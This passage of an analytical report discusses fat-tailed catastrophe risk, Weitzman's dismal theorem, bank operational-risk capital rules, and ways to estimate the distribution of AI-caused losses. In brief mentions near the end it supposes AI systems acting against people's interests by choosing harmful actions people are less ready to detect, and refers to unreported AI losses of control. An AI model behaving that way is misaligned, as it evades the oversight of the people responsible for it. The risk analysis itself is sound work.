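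Corral (2020), in *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"*, reanalysed the same 72 epidemics and found that a log-normal distribution fit them equally well. A log-normal variable is one whose logarithm follows the bell curve, and its average is always finite. Corral could not reject a Pareto tail for the 21 largest epidemics, but the fitted index kept rising as he raised the threshold for counting an epidemic as large. The index rose in the same way for data simulated from a log-normal distribution.

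Corral's fitted values give a finite but large average of about 25 million deaths per epidemic, more than half of which comes from impossible epidemics that kill more people than exist. Excluding those epidemics leaves about 11 million, which is still more than the 7 million from the Pareto method. The dispute over whether the tail is Pareto therefore matters less for a loss distribution than one might think, because both methods give an average well above the recorded one and both depend on the cap.

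Records of epidemics and wars also point to heavy tails. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani et al., 2021) measures epidemics since 1600 by deaths per year as a share of world population. It reports a tail index of 0.71 and estimates that an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza now occurs about once in 400 years. *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) covers 565 conflicts over two thousand years, each with more than 3,000 casualties. The average number of casualties again looked infinite until the analysis allowed for world population, and the corrected average was at least 1.5 times the recorded one.

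Cirillo and Taleb note that the usual death toll for China's eighth-century An Lushan rebellion, 13 million, could be ten times too high. They found that their results held even if a third of the conflicts were missing. Mixing causes may be a bigger problem, especially for epidemics, where the record combines plague, smallpox, cholera and influenza. In *Extreme value modelling of SARS-CoV-2 community transmission using discrete generalized Pareto distributions*, Daouia, Stupfler and Usseglio-Carleve (2023) studied superspreading, in which one person infects many others, and found that even two related coronaviruses differed too much to pool. For the virus that causes COVID-19, the tail of those case numbers was probably fat, but much less so than earlier work had predicted.

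### The dismal theorem

The average death toll from a catastrophe can't be infinite, because world population limits how many people can die. The economist Martin Weitzman found that an infinite result can instead come from uncertainty combined with people's strong aversion to becoming extremely poor. He called this the dismal theorem in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009).

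Set today's consumption per person to 1, let C be consumption per person in the distant future, and let z = −ln C measure how bad that future is. When z is 0, consumption is the same as today, and when z is 4.6, it is 99% lower. The theorem concerns how much people today would pay for one guaranteed extra unit of future consumption.

That price depends on how poor the future turns out to be. As in the models of extinction, let θ measure how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. One more unit is then worth C^−θ, or e^(θz), times as much to a future person as it is today. With θ = 2 and a 99% loss, it is worth 10,000 times as much. The price is the average of this over all possible futures, multiplied by a discount factor β:

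price = β × average of e^(θz)

Start with the easy case, in which z follows a bell curve with a known average m and a known spread s. The price is then finite:

price = β × exp(θm + θ²s² / 2)

However, the price rises extremely fast with the spread s. With θ = 2, m = 0 and no discounting, it is about 7 when s is 1, about 3,000 when s is 2, and about 66 million when s is 3.

In reality nobody knows the spread. Weitzman supposes that people start with a rough prior, in which the weight on a spread of s is proportional to s^−k, and then learn from n observations. Each observation divides the weight on a very large spread s by a factor proportional to s, so after n observations that weight falls as s^−(n+k).

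Very large spreads therefore become improbable but never impossible. When people average over every spread they still consider possible, the probability density of z has a fat tail, falling only as z^−(n+k), instead of the thin tail of a bell curve. More data make the tail thinner, but it stays fat with any finite amount of data. In *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, an earlier version of the argument, Weitzman (2007) gives the intuition that the rarer an event is, the less sure anyone can be of its probability.

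The last step multiplies the probability of a bad future by the value of an extra unit in it:

z^−(n+k) × e^(θz)

The first factor shrinks as a power of z and the second grows exponentially, so their product eventually grows without limit. Summing this product over all futures gives an infinite price for any n and k and any positive θ.

The product only starts to grow at about z = (n + k) / θ, though, which can be large. If n + k is 10 and θ is 2, growth starts at z = 5, where people live on 0.7% of today's consumption. If n + k is 100, it starts at z = 50, where someone who now lives on $50,000 a year would have about 10^−17 dollars. With a lot of evidence, then, the infinity comes entirely from incomes on which nobody could survive, while with little evidence it starts at levels of poverty that one can at least imagine.

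### Where the value of a life comes in

Weitzman knew that people die long before consumption reaches zero. To get a finite answer, he added a floor D, the consumption below which people die, and tied it to λ, a number like the value of a statistical life (VSL) but measured in multiples of a person's consumption. The floor is:

D = (1 + (θ − 1) × λ)^(−1 / (θ − 1))

With θ = 2, the floor is 1 / (1 + λ). Weitzman puts an individual's VSL at roughly 100 times consumption per person, which makes the floor about 1% of today's consumption. But he wants λ to cover the end of civilisation, or even of life on Earth, so he thinks it should be much higher. At λ = 1,000 the floor is 0.1%.

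Under the exact form of the dismal theorem, the price of a guaranteed future unit grows without limit as λ does, however much data people have. For any fixed λ the price is finite, but its size depends on λ, which nobody knows how to measure.

Weitzman gives one example in which the dependence is easy to see. If λ is 1,000 and there is a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people would give up about 83% of their consumption to avoid it. With θ = 2, his formula for wellbeing implies that the share they would give up to remove a probability q is:

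share = qλ / (1 + qλ)

| Probability of the catastrophe | λ = 100 | λ = 1,000 | λ = 10,000 | λ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 1% | 9% | 50% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 9% | 50% | 91% | 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 33% | 83% | 98% | 99.98% |

The share of consumption people would pay never reaches 100%, so the total stays finite. But a regulator who accepted a probability of 0.01% could justify spending 1% of consumption or 99% of it, depending on λ.

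### What the critics change

The first objection is that the best amount to spend can be finite even when the first unit is worth an infinite price. Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, attributes this point to John Horowitz and Andreas Lange, and to Larry Karp. Suppose you have a 1% chance of having nothing next year, and otherwise will have the same as this year. With θ = 2 and no discounting, the first cent you save has infinite value, because without it you could be left with nothing. Yet the best amount to save is only about 13% of your income. If the chance is 0.01%, it is about 3%.

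Millner answers that this assumes savings are sure to arrive. Cutting emissions may not prevent a climate catastrophe, so the worst futures may remain possible however much people spend. The total can then diverge as well, depending on how fat the tail is, how fast damage grows with temperature, and how large θ is.

William Nordhaus, whose models of climate economics were Weitzman's main target, raised several further objections. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, distinguishes problems where the tail matters but the best policy settles as rarer events are considered from problems where it never settles. For example, if planners writing a building code allow for ever rarer earthquakes, the safe distance from a fault might level off at a few hundred metres. Under the dismal theorem, the distance would keep increasing and never settle.

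He argued that the second kind of problem arises only under unusual assumptions. One is that the uncertain quantity has no limit. He used ancient ice to put an upper limit of about 12°C on the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and a hard limit removes the infinity. Another is that zero consumption is infinitely bad. This would imply that the world should pay $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid with a one in 10^20 chance of hitting, which is not how people behave.

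He also studied real economic collapses, measuring falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. The tail index was about 4.2 for falls of at least 15% and about 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. He concluded that with tails like these, θ would have to be around 4 to produce an infinite result, which is higher than economists normally assume.

That is less reassuring than it sounds, because Weitzman's price becomes infinite once θ reaches the index, one below the value that makes the expected loss of wellbeing infinite. The estimate of 2.4 has a standard error of 0.75, so a θ of 2 falls within the margin of error. The data also come from national disasters, in which the rest of the world could still trade and send aid, and include nothing like a worldwide collapse.

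Robert Pindyck's *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (2011) instead bounds the value of an extra unit of consumption. Millner reports that, depending on where the bound lies, people may then prefer a fat-tailed risk to a thin-tailed one. In an invented example, one risk is a 10% chance of losing $10 billion, an average loss of $1 billion. The other is a 1% chance of losing $10 billion and a 0.1% chance of losing $1 trillion, an average loss of $1.1 billion. If no loss counts for more than $500 billion, the second average falls to $0.6 billion, and the risk with the more extreme outcome looks better.

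Millner sorted these criticisms into three groups and accepted only one as decisive. He found that the objections about total willingness to pay and fat tails were formally correct, but that small changes to Weitzman's model could answer them. The fat tail, for example, depends on the prior belief about the spread, and another equally respectable way of expressing ignorance gives a thin tail. But even with limited warming, consumption could fall to zero at some temperature, and if θ is at least 1, any positive chance of that is enough to produce the dismal result.

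The objection he considered decisive is about wellbeing. Economists chose the formula behind θ partly because it is easy to work with, and they don't have to apply it to people with almost nothing. Other formulas make an extra unit very valuable, but not infinitely so, to someone at zero, which keeps the price finite even with very fat tails. The price can still be extremely sensitive to the new formula's parameter. In Millner's example, it varies by a factor of about 100 million over one range of that parameter and hardly at all over another.

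This moves the question from statistics to ethics, because someone has to decide how bad a catastrophe is for society. Surveys may not settle that, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the total. Millner showed that this can make total wellbeing infinitely negative even if each person's wellbeing is finite.

Millner also pointed out that Weitzman's model has no deaths in it. It describes a future person who keeps getting poorer, whereas in a real catastrophe people would die. He proposed adding up the wellbeing of everyone alive, after subtracting from each person's wellbeing the minimum level that makes a life worth adding. As consumption approaches zero, so does the number of people in the sum. If the population falls fast enough, the worst future has a value of zero rather than minus infinity. The loss is then everything people would otherwise have had,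 which is finite, like most of the extinction figures based on the VSL.

Weitzman anticipated some of this in the 2009 paper, where he wrote that any analyst can remove the infinity with a bound, but that the result will then be a very large number that depends on the bound. He conceded more in *Fat Tails and the Social Cost of Carbon* (Weitzman 2013), where he calls the theorem "an absurd result", since no society would pay an infinite amount to avoid one ton of carbon dioxide, and recommends it only as a cautionary tale. He also describes Millner's overall assessment as fair.

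He did not retract the warning about tails, and he applied it directly to VaR. If the tail is thin, an analyst can cut off the distribution at some extreme value and lose little. If the tail is fat, the answer depends on the cut-off chosen, so a cut-off like VaR's isn't legitimate. None of the criticisms above refutes this part of the argument, because it requires only that the probability of large losses falls too slowly as the losses grow. The death-toll example has the same problem, without any assumption about θ.

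### Do AI harms meet the premises?

Weitzman listed "runaway computer systems" among half a dozen possible catastrophes that might rival climate change, but he did not analyse them. He explained that he would sort such cases by the strength of the evidence (n) and of prior knowledge (k). For asteroids, the evidence is strong because people know the orbits and past collision rates. For genetically modified crops, prior knowledge gives reason to doubt that an escaped gene would take over, because countless mutations have already gone through natural selection. For climate change, he thought both were weak, because nobody had ever added so much carbon dioxide to the atmosphere so fast.

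Advanced AI looks more like his climate case. No system has yet outperformed people at everything, and no known law limits what such a system could do. But the theorem also requires losses to take the form of lower consumption, and only some AI harms do.

The dismal theorem fits most cybercrime badly, because cybercrime produces thousands of cases a year and its victims can lose no more than they own. Computer worms are the exception. They spread, so the doubling argument applies until they run out of vulnerable machines. Epidemic records provide no information about the tail index for worms, and there seems to be no published estimate of a tail index for any kind of AI-caused harm.

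The case for using a historical tail is strongest for an AI-assisted epidemic, because once a pathogen is spreading, the number of further doublings depends on contagion and on how people respond, not on whether a person released it. If AI only made such epidemics more frequent, the tail index from past epidemics would still apply. With an index below 1, VaR would then rise proportionally more than the frequency. For example, with an index of 0.8 and a minimum of 1,000 deaths, raising the yearly chance of an epidemic from 1% to 10% would raise the 99.9% VaR from about 18,000 deaths to 316,000.

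AI might also change the index, in either direction. An attacker could choose or alter a pathogen to spread further than natural ones, in which case the historical tail would be too thin. But most recorded epidemics happened before anyone knew what caused infection, and AI could help researchers develop vaccines faster. Both effects would change the chance of one more doubling, and when that chance is near one half, a few percentage points make a large difference. An analyst who takes 0.62 or 0.71 from history is therefore assuming that two large, opposite effects cancel out.

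There is less reason to expect this tail for attacks that don't spread. A chemical release harms the people near it, and the toll depends on the amount of chemical and the size of the crowd. Terrorists could still carry out attacks of very different sizes, but these attacks would lack the contagion that makes epidemics so extreme.

Extinction is already at the cap, so it adds its probability times the whole population to the average, regardless of the tail index of smaller disasters. Weitzman's model measures catastrophe by lost consumption, so a permanent loss of control that left people as rich as before would not count as a loss in it.

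Damage to public knowledge has no natural size, so a tail index can't be applied to it. Switzerland's price list for lost trust does have a numerical scale, but the scale stops at a top class. This rules out an infinite average loss, though the officials who wrote the list probably didn't intend a judgment about tails.

### Limits of population and wealth

Deaths cannot exceed the world's population, so the number of deaths is finite, and so is any total that assigns each death a fixed price. The amount people would pay to avoid the harm is also finite because their wealth is limited. Only the compensation they would demand for accepting it remains unbounded, as it did for extinction.

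None of these limits is a useful capital requirement. Deaths certainly cannot exceed 8 billion, but that cap is so far above any recorded epidemic that the average depends on the probability of death tolls between the largest on record and the end of humanity. A lower cap may be right, perhaps because modern medicine would surely stop an epidemic before it killed a billion people, but choosing it would still affect the ES more than anything in the data.

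Comparisons between safeguards depend less on assumptions about the tail than estimates of the loss itself do. Suppose screening orders for synthetic DNA would halve the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic without changing how large one would be. Screening would then halve the average loss, whatever cap and tail index are assumed. It would also halve the 99% ES, as long as the yearly chance was already below 1% and there are no other losses. A regulator could rank two such safeguards without first choosing a cap or tail index.

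The ranking fails when the safeguards reduce different harms. To compare the DNA screening with a filter that halves phishing losses, the regulator needs to know the average epidemic loss, which depends on the cap. The regulator also needs the cap to value safeguards that shorten an epidemic, because their value comes from the doublings they prevent.

Millner doubted that people today could protect the future from climate change with certainty, because carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries. But a developer that hasn't released an AI model can remove the risk of releasing it by keeping it private. Karp's objection is strong for that decision, and the amount worth giving up is finite even if the price of the first unit is infinite. The objection no longer holds once anyone can download the model, because nobody can recall the copies.

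## Estimating and testing a distribution with almost no data

Whatever tail index or cap is chosen for AI losses, the resulting 99.9% one-year value-at-risk (VaR) is nearly impossible to check against events. Losses should exceed that figure only once in 1,000 years on average, and ChatGPT has been public only since November 2022.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose a developer claims that its chance of causing a loss above some amount is 0.1% a year, and no such loss occurs. The table shows how probable that would be for three possible values of the true yearly chance.

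| Length of clean record | True chance 0.1% | True chance 1% | True chance 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 99.6% | 96.1% | 65.6% |
| 10 years | 99.0% | 90.4% | 34.9% |
| 50 years | 95.1% | 60.5% | 0.5% |
| 250 years | 77.9% | 8.1% | almost zero |
| 1,000 years | 36.8% | 0.004% | almost zero |

If a developer claimed a yearly risk of 0.1% but its true risk was 10%, it would still have about a two in three chance of a clean record after four years. Ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 clean years, because 0.999^2,995 is about 5%.

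A single loss above the stated amount would be much stronger evidence. It would discredit the claim, because the chance of at least one such loss in ten years is 1% if the claim is right and 65% if the risk is a hundred times higher. For the harms that worry people most, though, that evidence would come too late to prevent them.

A short record also can't be used to estimate the 99.9% VaR directly. Ten years of data have only about a 1% chance of including even one loss as large as the true VaR, so an analyst who used the worst recorded loss as the estimate would almost certainly set it too low. Pooling data across developers helps a little. Five developers over four years give 20 developer-years, or fewer in effect if their systems share weaknesses.

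### How banks test a daily estimate

Banks get around this by testing a different number, the one-day 99% VaR. The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of 'backtesting'* (1996) had them compare their models' estimates with 250 days of actual trading results. The Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* explains that the test uses a single day because, over longer periods, a bank's positions change so much that the actual result no longer tests the estimate. An AI developer would have the same problem with a yearly figure, since it may release several new models in that time.

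Even 250 observations make a weak test. Suppose a supervisor rejects any model with too many exceedances, meaning days on which the loss was larger than the VaR. The Committee's guidance gives the chance of each kind of mistake:

| Supervisor rejects the model at | Accurate model rejected | Model that covers 98% of days accepted | Model that covers 97% accepted | Model that covers 95% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
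| 5 or more exceedances | 10.8% | 43.9% | 12.8% | 0.5% |
| 7 or more | 1.4% | 76.4% | 37.5% | 3.1% |
| 10 or more | under 0.1% | 97.0% | 77.9% | 19.5% |

A model that covers 98% of days has twice as many exceedances as it should, but it passes the strictest of these tests 44% of the time. The Committee concluded that no single cut-off makes it rare both to reject an accurate model and to accept an inaccurate one, so it uses three zones. A model with up to four exceedances is in the green zone, and one with ten or more is in the red zone. Between five and nine, the model is in the amber zone, and the bank can present more information about it before the supervisor acts.

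A supervisor would need 2,500 years of results to test a one-year 99.9% VaR as well as this, because an accurate model would take that long, on average, to produce the same two or three exceedances. The test also counts exceedances but ignores their size, so a good result is weak evidence that the model's expected shortfall (ES) is accurate.

### Banks' own models of operational risk

Regulators have already tried to set capital requirements for operational risk using models of rare, skewed losses with short records. Danielsson gives the usual definition of operational risk as the risk of losses from inadequate or failed internal processes, people and systems, or from external events. Examples include fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. These have more in common with AI harms than trading losses do, because they happen irregularly and depend on what people and organisations do.

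Under Basel II's Advanced Measurement Approach (AMA), a bank could use its own model of these losses if its supervisor approved. The capital had to match a 99.9% confidence level over one year, but the bank needed only five years of its own loss data, or three when it first adopted the approach.

Most of these banks used the loss distribution approach, which works like this:

1. Sort past losses into cells by line of business and type of event. The Basel II categories allowed up to 56 cells.
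2. For each cell, estimate how many losses occur per year, usually with a Poisson distribution, which describes independent events that arrive at a constant average rate.
3. Fit a second distribution to the sizes of the losses.
4. Simulate a year by drawing a number of losses, drawing a size for each, and adding them up.
5. Repeat this many thousands of times, take the 99.9th percentile, and combine the cells.

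The difficulty lies in the third step. When sizes have a fat tail, a terrible year is nearly always the result of one enormous loss. Klaus Böcker and Claudia Klüppelberg used this fact in 2005 to derive a shortcut. If a bank has λ losses a year, its 99.9% VaR is roughly the size that a single loss exceeds with probability 0.001/λ. For a Pareto tail with smallest loss L and tail index α, this gives:

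VaR ≈ L × (λ / 0.001)^(1/α)

A hypothetical bank has 25 losses a year, each of at least €1 million, with a tail index of 1.5. Its 99.9% annual VaR is about €1 million × 25,000^(1/1.5), or €855 million, a size that only one loss in 25,000 would reach. In five years the bank records 125 losses, so it has to estimate the size of a loss 200 times rarer than a one-in-125 loss.

With 125 losses, the standard error of the tail index is about 0.13. A range of two standard errors on either side of the estimate runs from an index of 1.23, which gives a VaR of €3.7 billion, to 1.77, which gives €307 million. Two banks with identical risks could therefore report figures that differ by a factor of twelve purely by chance, even if both knew that the tail was Pareto.

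Kabir Dutta and Jason Perry fitted several distributions to the same American banks' losses in *A Tale of Tails* (2006), and found that the choice of distribution made a large difference to the capital required. Banks chose the distribution themselves, along with how finely to divide losses into categories, how much weight to give other banks' losses, and how to include staff estimates about events that had not yet happened. Each choice changed the bank's own capital requirement, so banks had a reason to prefer choices that lowered it.

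One new loss could also change the result substantially. Suppose the invented bank suffers a €1 billion loss. The standard estimate of the index is the number of losses divided by the sum of ln(loss / L). The sum was 125 / 1.5 = 83.3, and the new loss adds ln(1,000) = 6.9, so the estimate falls to 126 / 90.2 = 1.40. The estimated VaR rises 66%, from €855 million to €1.42 billion, although the bank may be no riskier than it was the day before.

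Société Générale lost €4.9 billion in January 2008 when it closed one trader's unauthorised positions. Other banks then had to decide whether to include that loss in their own models, and at what size.

Losses from lawsuits also enter loss records late. American banks sold most of their subprime mortgage securities before 2008, but Bank of America did not agree to its $16.65 billion settlement over them until August 2014. A model fitted in 2010 would have missed the largest loss from conduct that had already ended. Courts may be just as slow with claims against AI developers.

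### The formula that replaced the models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* (2016) proposed removing the AMA. The Committee had reviewed the banks' models and found them so complex and so varied that they made risk-weighted assets harder to compare and eroded confidence in capital ratios. One formula would replace the models and also, according to a Basel Committee (2016) press release, the three simpler methods that other banks used.

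The formula has two ingredients, which the European Banking Federation's *EBF final response to the BCBS consultative* (2016) identifies as a Business Indicator and the bank's internal loss experience. The Business Indicator measures the bank's size from its income and expenses. In the version that the Committee adopted in December 2017, capital is 12% of the first €1 billion of the indicator, 15% of the part up to €30 billion and 18% of the rest, times a multiplier:

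multiplier = ln(e − 1 + (15 × average yearly loss / capital before the multiplier)^0.8)

A bank with an indicator of €10 billion and losses averaging €98 million a year over ten years has capital of €1.47 billion before the multiplier. Its multiplier is exactly 1, so it holds €1.47 billion. An extra €1 billion loss would raise the average to €198 million, the multiplier to 1.25 and the capital to €1.83 billion. That is a 25% increase, compared with 66% for the invented model above.

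In exchange for this stability, the formula no longer estimates a particular bank's 99.9th percentile, and a bank that improves its controls must wait years for a lower requirement. Countries may also fix the multiplier at 1. The EU has done this, so an EU bank's own losses have no effect on this part of its capital requirement.

The episode is fairly strong evidence against letting AI developers set their capital from their own models. Banks had thousands of losses, all measured in money, and supervisors with long experience of models, yet regulators still gave up on that approach. The episode is weaker evidence against a single model that a public body runs for everyone, because much of the trouble came from banks making different choices. The formula would also be hard to copy for AI. Friedman's proxies for a developer's risk, such as computing power and revenue, could replace the Business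 Indicator, but regulators chose the percentages for banks after collecting loss data from many of them, and nobody has comparable data on AI.

### Scenario writers and underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose to fill the gap with imagined losses. They want to avoid what the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the habit of assuming that the worst event on record is the worst that can happen. Their mathematical starting point is a compound Poisson process, which is also the model behind the banks' loss distribution approach:

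total loss = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N, the number of catastrophes in the period, follows a Poisson distribution, and each Z is the size of one catastrophe. The banks estimated both from their records. *Dark Speculation* adds insurance underwriters' estimates for catastrophes that a separate team of writers has imagined.

Their template is a data call for terrorism insurers under the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act. Every insurer estimates the cost of the same invented attack, so the results are easier to compare than the banks' models were.

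However, insurers answering the data call estimate the size of the loss, not its probability. They can do this from their own records of the buildings and workers they cover, but they have no such records for the chance that somebody uses AI in a new kind of attack. The precedent therefore supports only the easier half of the task underwriters would have, which is estimating the size of a loss.

### The update step

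The procedure works in rounds. Writers produce a scenario, underwriters estimate its probability and loss, and an agency adds the result to a running estimate, publishes it and commissions another scenario. Real events enter at the same time. The estimate of the yearly loss after each round is:

observed frequency × average observed loss + imagined frequency × average imagined loss

The frequency of real events is the number of events divided by the years of observation. Suppose two AI incidents in ten years cost $30 million and $50 million. The frequency is 0.2 a year and the average loss is $40 million, so the starting estimate of the expected loss is $8 million a year.

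In the first round, the underwriters give a scenario a 0.5% chance per year and a loss of $20 billion, which adds $100 million a year and brings the estimate to $108 million. The second scenario has a 0.05% chance per year and a loss of $200 billion, so it also adds $100 million, for a total of $208 million. If a real incident then costs $100 million in the eleventh year, the observed part becomes 3/11 × $60 million, or about $16 million, and the total rises to about $216 million.

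The tail measures respond differently from these averages. The second scenario leaves the 99.9% VaR at about $20 billion but raises the 99.9% ES from $20 billion to $110 billion, because the larger catastrophe now makes up half of the worst 0.1% of years. If a developer's required capital were based on ES, writing one more scenario could multiply it by more than five.

The paper leaves unclear how to combine expected losses when writers produce several scenarios of the same kind, because one equation adds them and another divides the sum by the number of rounds. Adding is right if the scenarios are separate dangers, and averaging if they are different accounts of the same one. Two scenarios with expected losses of $100 million each come to $200 million or $100 million, depending on which an analyst assumes.

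Keeping the writers and the underwriters apart helps because someone who has just written a vivid account of a disaster may overestimate its probability. Carpenter and colleagues worry about scenarios whose expected loss is so high that a regulator would ban or delay a technology. Underwriters who work independently can assign such a scenario a low probability if they find it unlikely, but this safeguard fails if they share the writers' anxiety. A single exaggerated estimate distorts the results most in the early rounds, when there are few others to offset it.

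The paper also includes a proof that an analyst who doesn't use scenarios will underestimate the expected loss. If such an analyst notices only a fifth of the imagined risks, they miss four-fifths of the imagined losses. But the proof measures this bias against the underwriters' own estimate, so it can't show that the underwriters are right. Carpenter and colleagues accept that imagined catastrophes provide no check against reality. They allow for errors in the underwriters' loss figures, but assume that these errors average out to zero. If the underwriters all erred in the same direction, they would become more confident in a wrong answer as the rounds went on.

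### The assumption of a finite average

The model requires the average size of a catastrophe to be finite. Its uncertainty formulas also require a finite variance, which for a Pareto tail means a tail index above 2. Estimates of the index for past epidemics, 0.62 and 0.71, are too low to meet either condition.

In practice, the procedure would always produce a finite average, because writers produce a finite number of scenarios and underwriters attach a finite sum to each, but the average would depend on when the writers stopped. The two scenarios above, a $20 billion loss with a 0.5% chance and a $200 billion loss with a 0.05% chance, would each add $100 million a year to the estimate. A third in the same series, $2 trillion at 0.005%, would add another $100 million, and so would a fourth. With a tail index of 1, the estimate would keep rising for as long as the writers kept imagining larger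 disasters.

Under Carpenter and colleagues' stopping rule, the agency should commission another scenario as long as the better estimate and the new ideas for prevention are worth more than the round costs. They prove that a best stopping point exists, but the proof assumes that average losses are finite. For contagious harms, the rule is therefore least reliable where losses are largest. Capping losses at the world's population would make the proof hold, but the answer would then depend on the cap.

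### Events that nobody has listed

A more basic objection is that no one can list all the possible harms. Doctors may not know how often a new drug will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and where to look for it. Carpenter and colleagues accept that no one can anticipate all the ways frontier AI could cause extreme harm. John Kay and Mervyn King call this kind of ignorance radical uncertainty.

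They reply by dividing events into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that no one has imagined yet. Each round of scenario work moves an event from the third group to the second. Waiting would eventually reveal all of them too, but scenario work reveals them sooner and without anyone being harmed.

The reply is correct but incomplete. A regulator who has considered fifty kinds of disaster is better prepared than one who has considered five. But setting a capital requirement requires an estimate of the risk from unlisted kinds, and the number of scenarios already written doesn't provide one. Fifty scenarios would cover most of the possible kinds of catastrophe if there were 60, but almost none if there were 6,000. Even 59 out of 60 would not be enough if the missing kind carried most of the expected loss.

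In 1953, I. J. Good published a method, which he credited to Alan Turing, for estimating the chance that the next observation will be of a new kind. It is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. If a regulator has records of 40 AI incidents, and 12 of them are the only one of their kind, the chance that the next is of a new kind is about 30%. A fall in this figure over the years would show that the list of known kinds was becoming more complete. But the list could still be missing the rare disasters that determine the tail, because it covers only incidents that happen often enough to be recorded.

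The unlisted group can also grow, because every new ability of an AI system may create dangers that did not exist when the writers began. Carpenter and colleagues accept that optimal scenario work might never end. They also suggest that AI systems acting against people's interests might favour harmful actions nobody has imagined, since people would be less ready to detect them. Some scenarios would then have to stay secret, which conflicts with the step where the agency publishes each one. A published list could also help human attackers.

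Scenario writers tend to produce variations on disasters they have already heard of, or on the subjects they know best. Using several teams with different backgrounds would help, and a regulator could compare their lists. Little overlap would suggest that many more dangers were missing from all of them.

### Borrowing a distribution from something similar

Perrier instead borrows distributions from similar processes that don't use AI, and calls them lookalike distributions. He describes two versions. The first keeps the borrowed distribution for ordinary results and adds a small chance of a draw from a much fatter tail. The second starts with the borrowed distribution unchanged, refits it as AI data arrive, and switches to a different shape if a statistical test shows a poor fit.

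In his logistics example, warehouse workers take 10 units of time on average to pick an order. He assumes robots take 8, but that 2% of the time the result comes from a fat-tailed Pareto distribution instead. He makes similar changes to demand forecasting and delivery, then simulates the whole chain in two ways. One simulation uses a copula to link the three stages so that bad results can coincide. The other uses a Markov chain to move the process between states such as normal operation and major failure.

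| Method | Use of AI | Average | 95% VaR | 95% ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copula | None | 12.97 | 42.84 | 50.45 |
| Copula | Every stage | 11.83 | 30.58 | 63.09 |
| Markov chain | None | 39.57 | 91.44 | 129.83 |
| Markov chain | Every stage | 43.94 | 166.60 | 210.77 |

The numbers stand for cost or time in arbitrary units. With the copula, full automation cuts VaR by 29% and raises ES by 25%. With the Markov chain, it raises VaR by 82% and ES by 62%. A rule based on VaR would therefore reward the firm for automating under the copula and punish it under the Markov chain. Perrier presents these as toy results, and the inputs, including the 2%, are invented.

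A warehouse firm can soon replace the invented figure with a measured one, because a robot that fails badly in 2% of its runs will do so about five times in 250 working days. A catastrophe with a yearly chance of 0.1% is too rare to measure this way. New data would improve the estimate of ordinary results but barely change the added tail.

The estimate would then depend heavily on the choice of comparison. For an AI-driven attack that spreads from machine to machine, an analyst could use data on past computer worms, ordinary malware or epidemics. Their distributions have very different tails, and there are no AI cases to show which is closest.

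### Building a rare event from common parts

Nuclear engineers partly solved a similar problem. Reactor meltdowns were too rare for them to estimate the frequency by counting, so they estimated how often each valve, pump and operator would fail and combined the figures. Ziosi and colleagues describe two techniques for doing this. Fault trees work backwards from an accident to its causes, and event trees work forwards from a first failure to its possible results. SaferAI's models of cybercrime have a similar structure, with a probability for each step of an attack.

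The American *Reactor Safety Study* (1975) estimated by this method that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. By 2011, the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,500 years and five had suffered severe core damage, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima, or about one every 2,900 years of operation. The comparison is a little unfair, since the study covered only American designs and Chernobyl was a very different reactor. Still, the three Fukushima reactors failed together because one tsunami cut off their power, and multiplying separate failure rates is misleading when one cause can disable several safeguards at once.

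AI developers could use the same approach, and testers can already measure some of the steps. But engineers had failure records for pumps, while many of the probabilities in an AI risk model are expert estimates. Ziosi and colleagues note that the limits of expert judgment for frontier AI remain underexplored, and warn that numerical scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. A single flaw shared by all copies of a model could also cause many failures at once, as the tsunami did.

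### A moving target

All these methods assume that the process is stationary, meaning that next year will resemble the years used for the estimate. Frontier AI isn't stationary, and it is changing fast. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) found that this length had doubled every 89 days since 2024. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models complete 80% of the time doubles every 4.2 months.

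Over the one-year period of a capital rule, the slower rate means a sevenfold increase and the faster one a seventeenfold increase. Losses need not grow in proportion, because defenders use the same systems and the ability to do a task does not always lead to harm. But a distribution fitted in January may describe systems that few people still use in December. SaferAI's late-2025 estimate of cybercrime losses became outdated within months, as the best models' test scores rose.

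More data don't solve this, because the rate of incidents may have changed since the older data were collected. Suppose a kind of incident happens once in the first year, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 times in the following years. The average is 6.2 a year, but if the trend continues, there will be 32 next year, about five times as many. An analyst who used only the last year's figure would still predict half the actual number, and would have only 16 of the 31 cases to work from. Fitting the trend gives the right answer only if the doubling continues.

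Assuming that incidents follow a Poisson distribution can distort the VaR even when the average loss is correct. Carpenter and colleagues concede that real attacks often come in clusters, for example after criminals discover a new method. With an average of two incidents a year, the probability of ten or more in one year is about 1 in 21,500 if incidents are independent, but about 1 in 5 if they always arrive ten at a time, once every five years on average.

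Perrier suggests continual updating and models whose probabilities change over time, which would help most with frequent events. If a model predicts five contained incidents a month and the true rate is ten, a year will bring about 120 incidents instead of the expected 60, a difference far too large to be chance. A regulator could test such forecasts every quarter and stop relying on models that fail. But it would still have to guess what share of contained incidents would grow into a catastrophe.

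Even that test needs a reliable count. Ziosi and colleagues say that public databases of AI incidents are voluntary and don't work together as aviation's reporting systems do. If California is right about how many of OpenAI's losses of control were not made public, an analyst relying on public reports would have estimated their frequency at about a third of the real figure.

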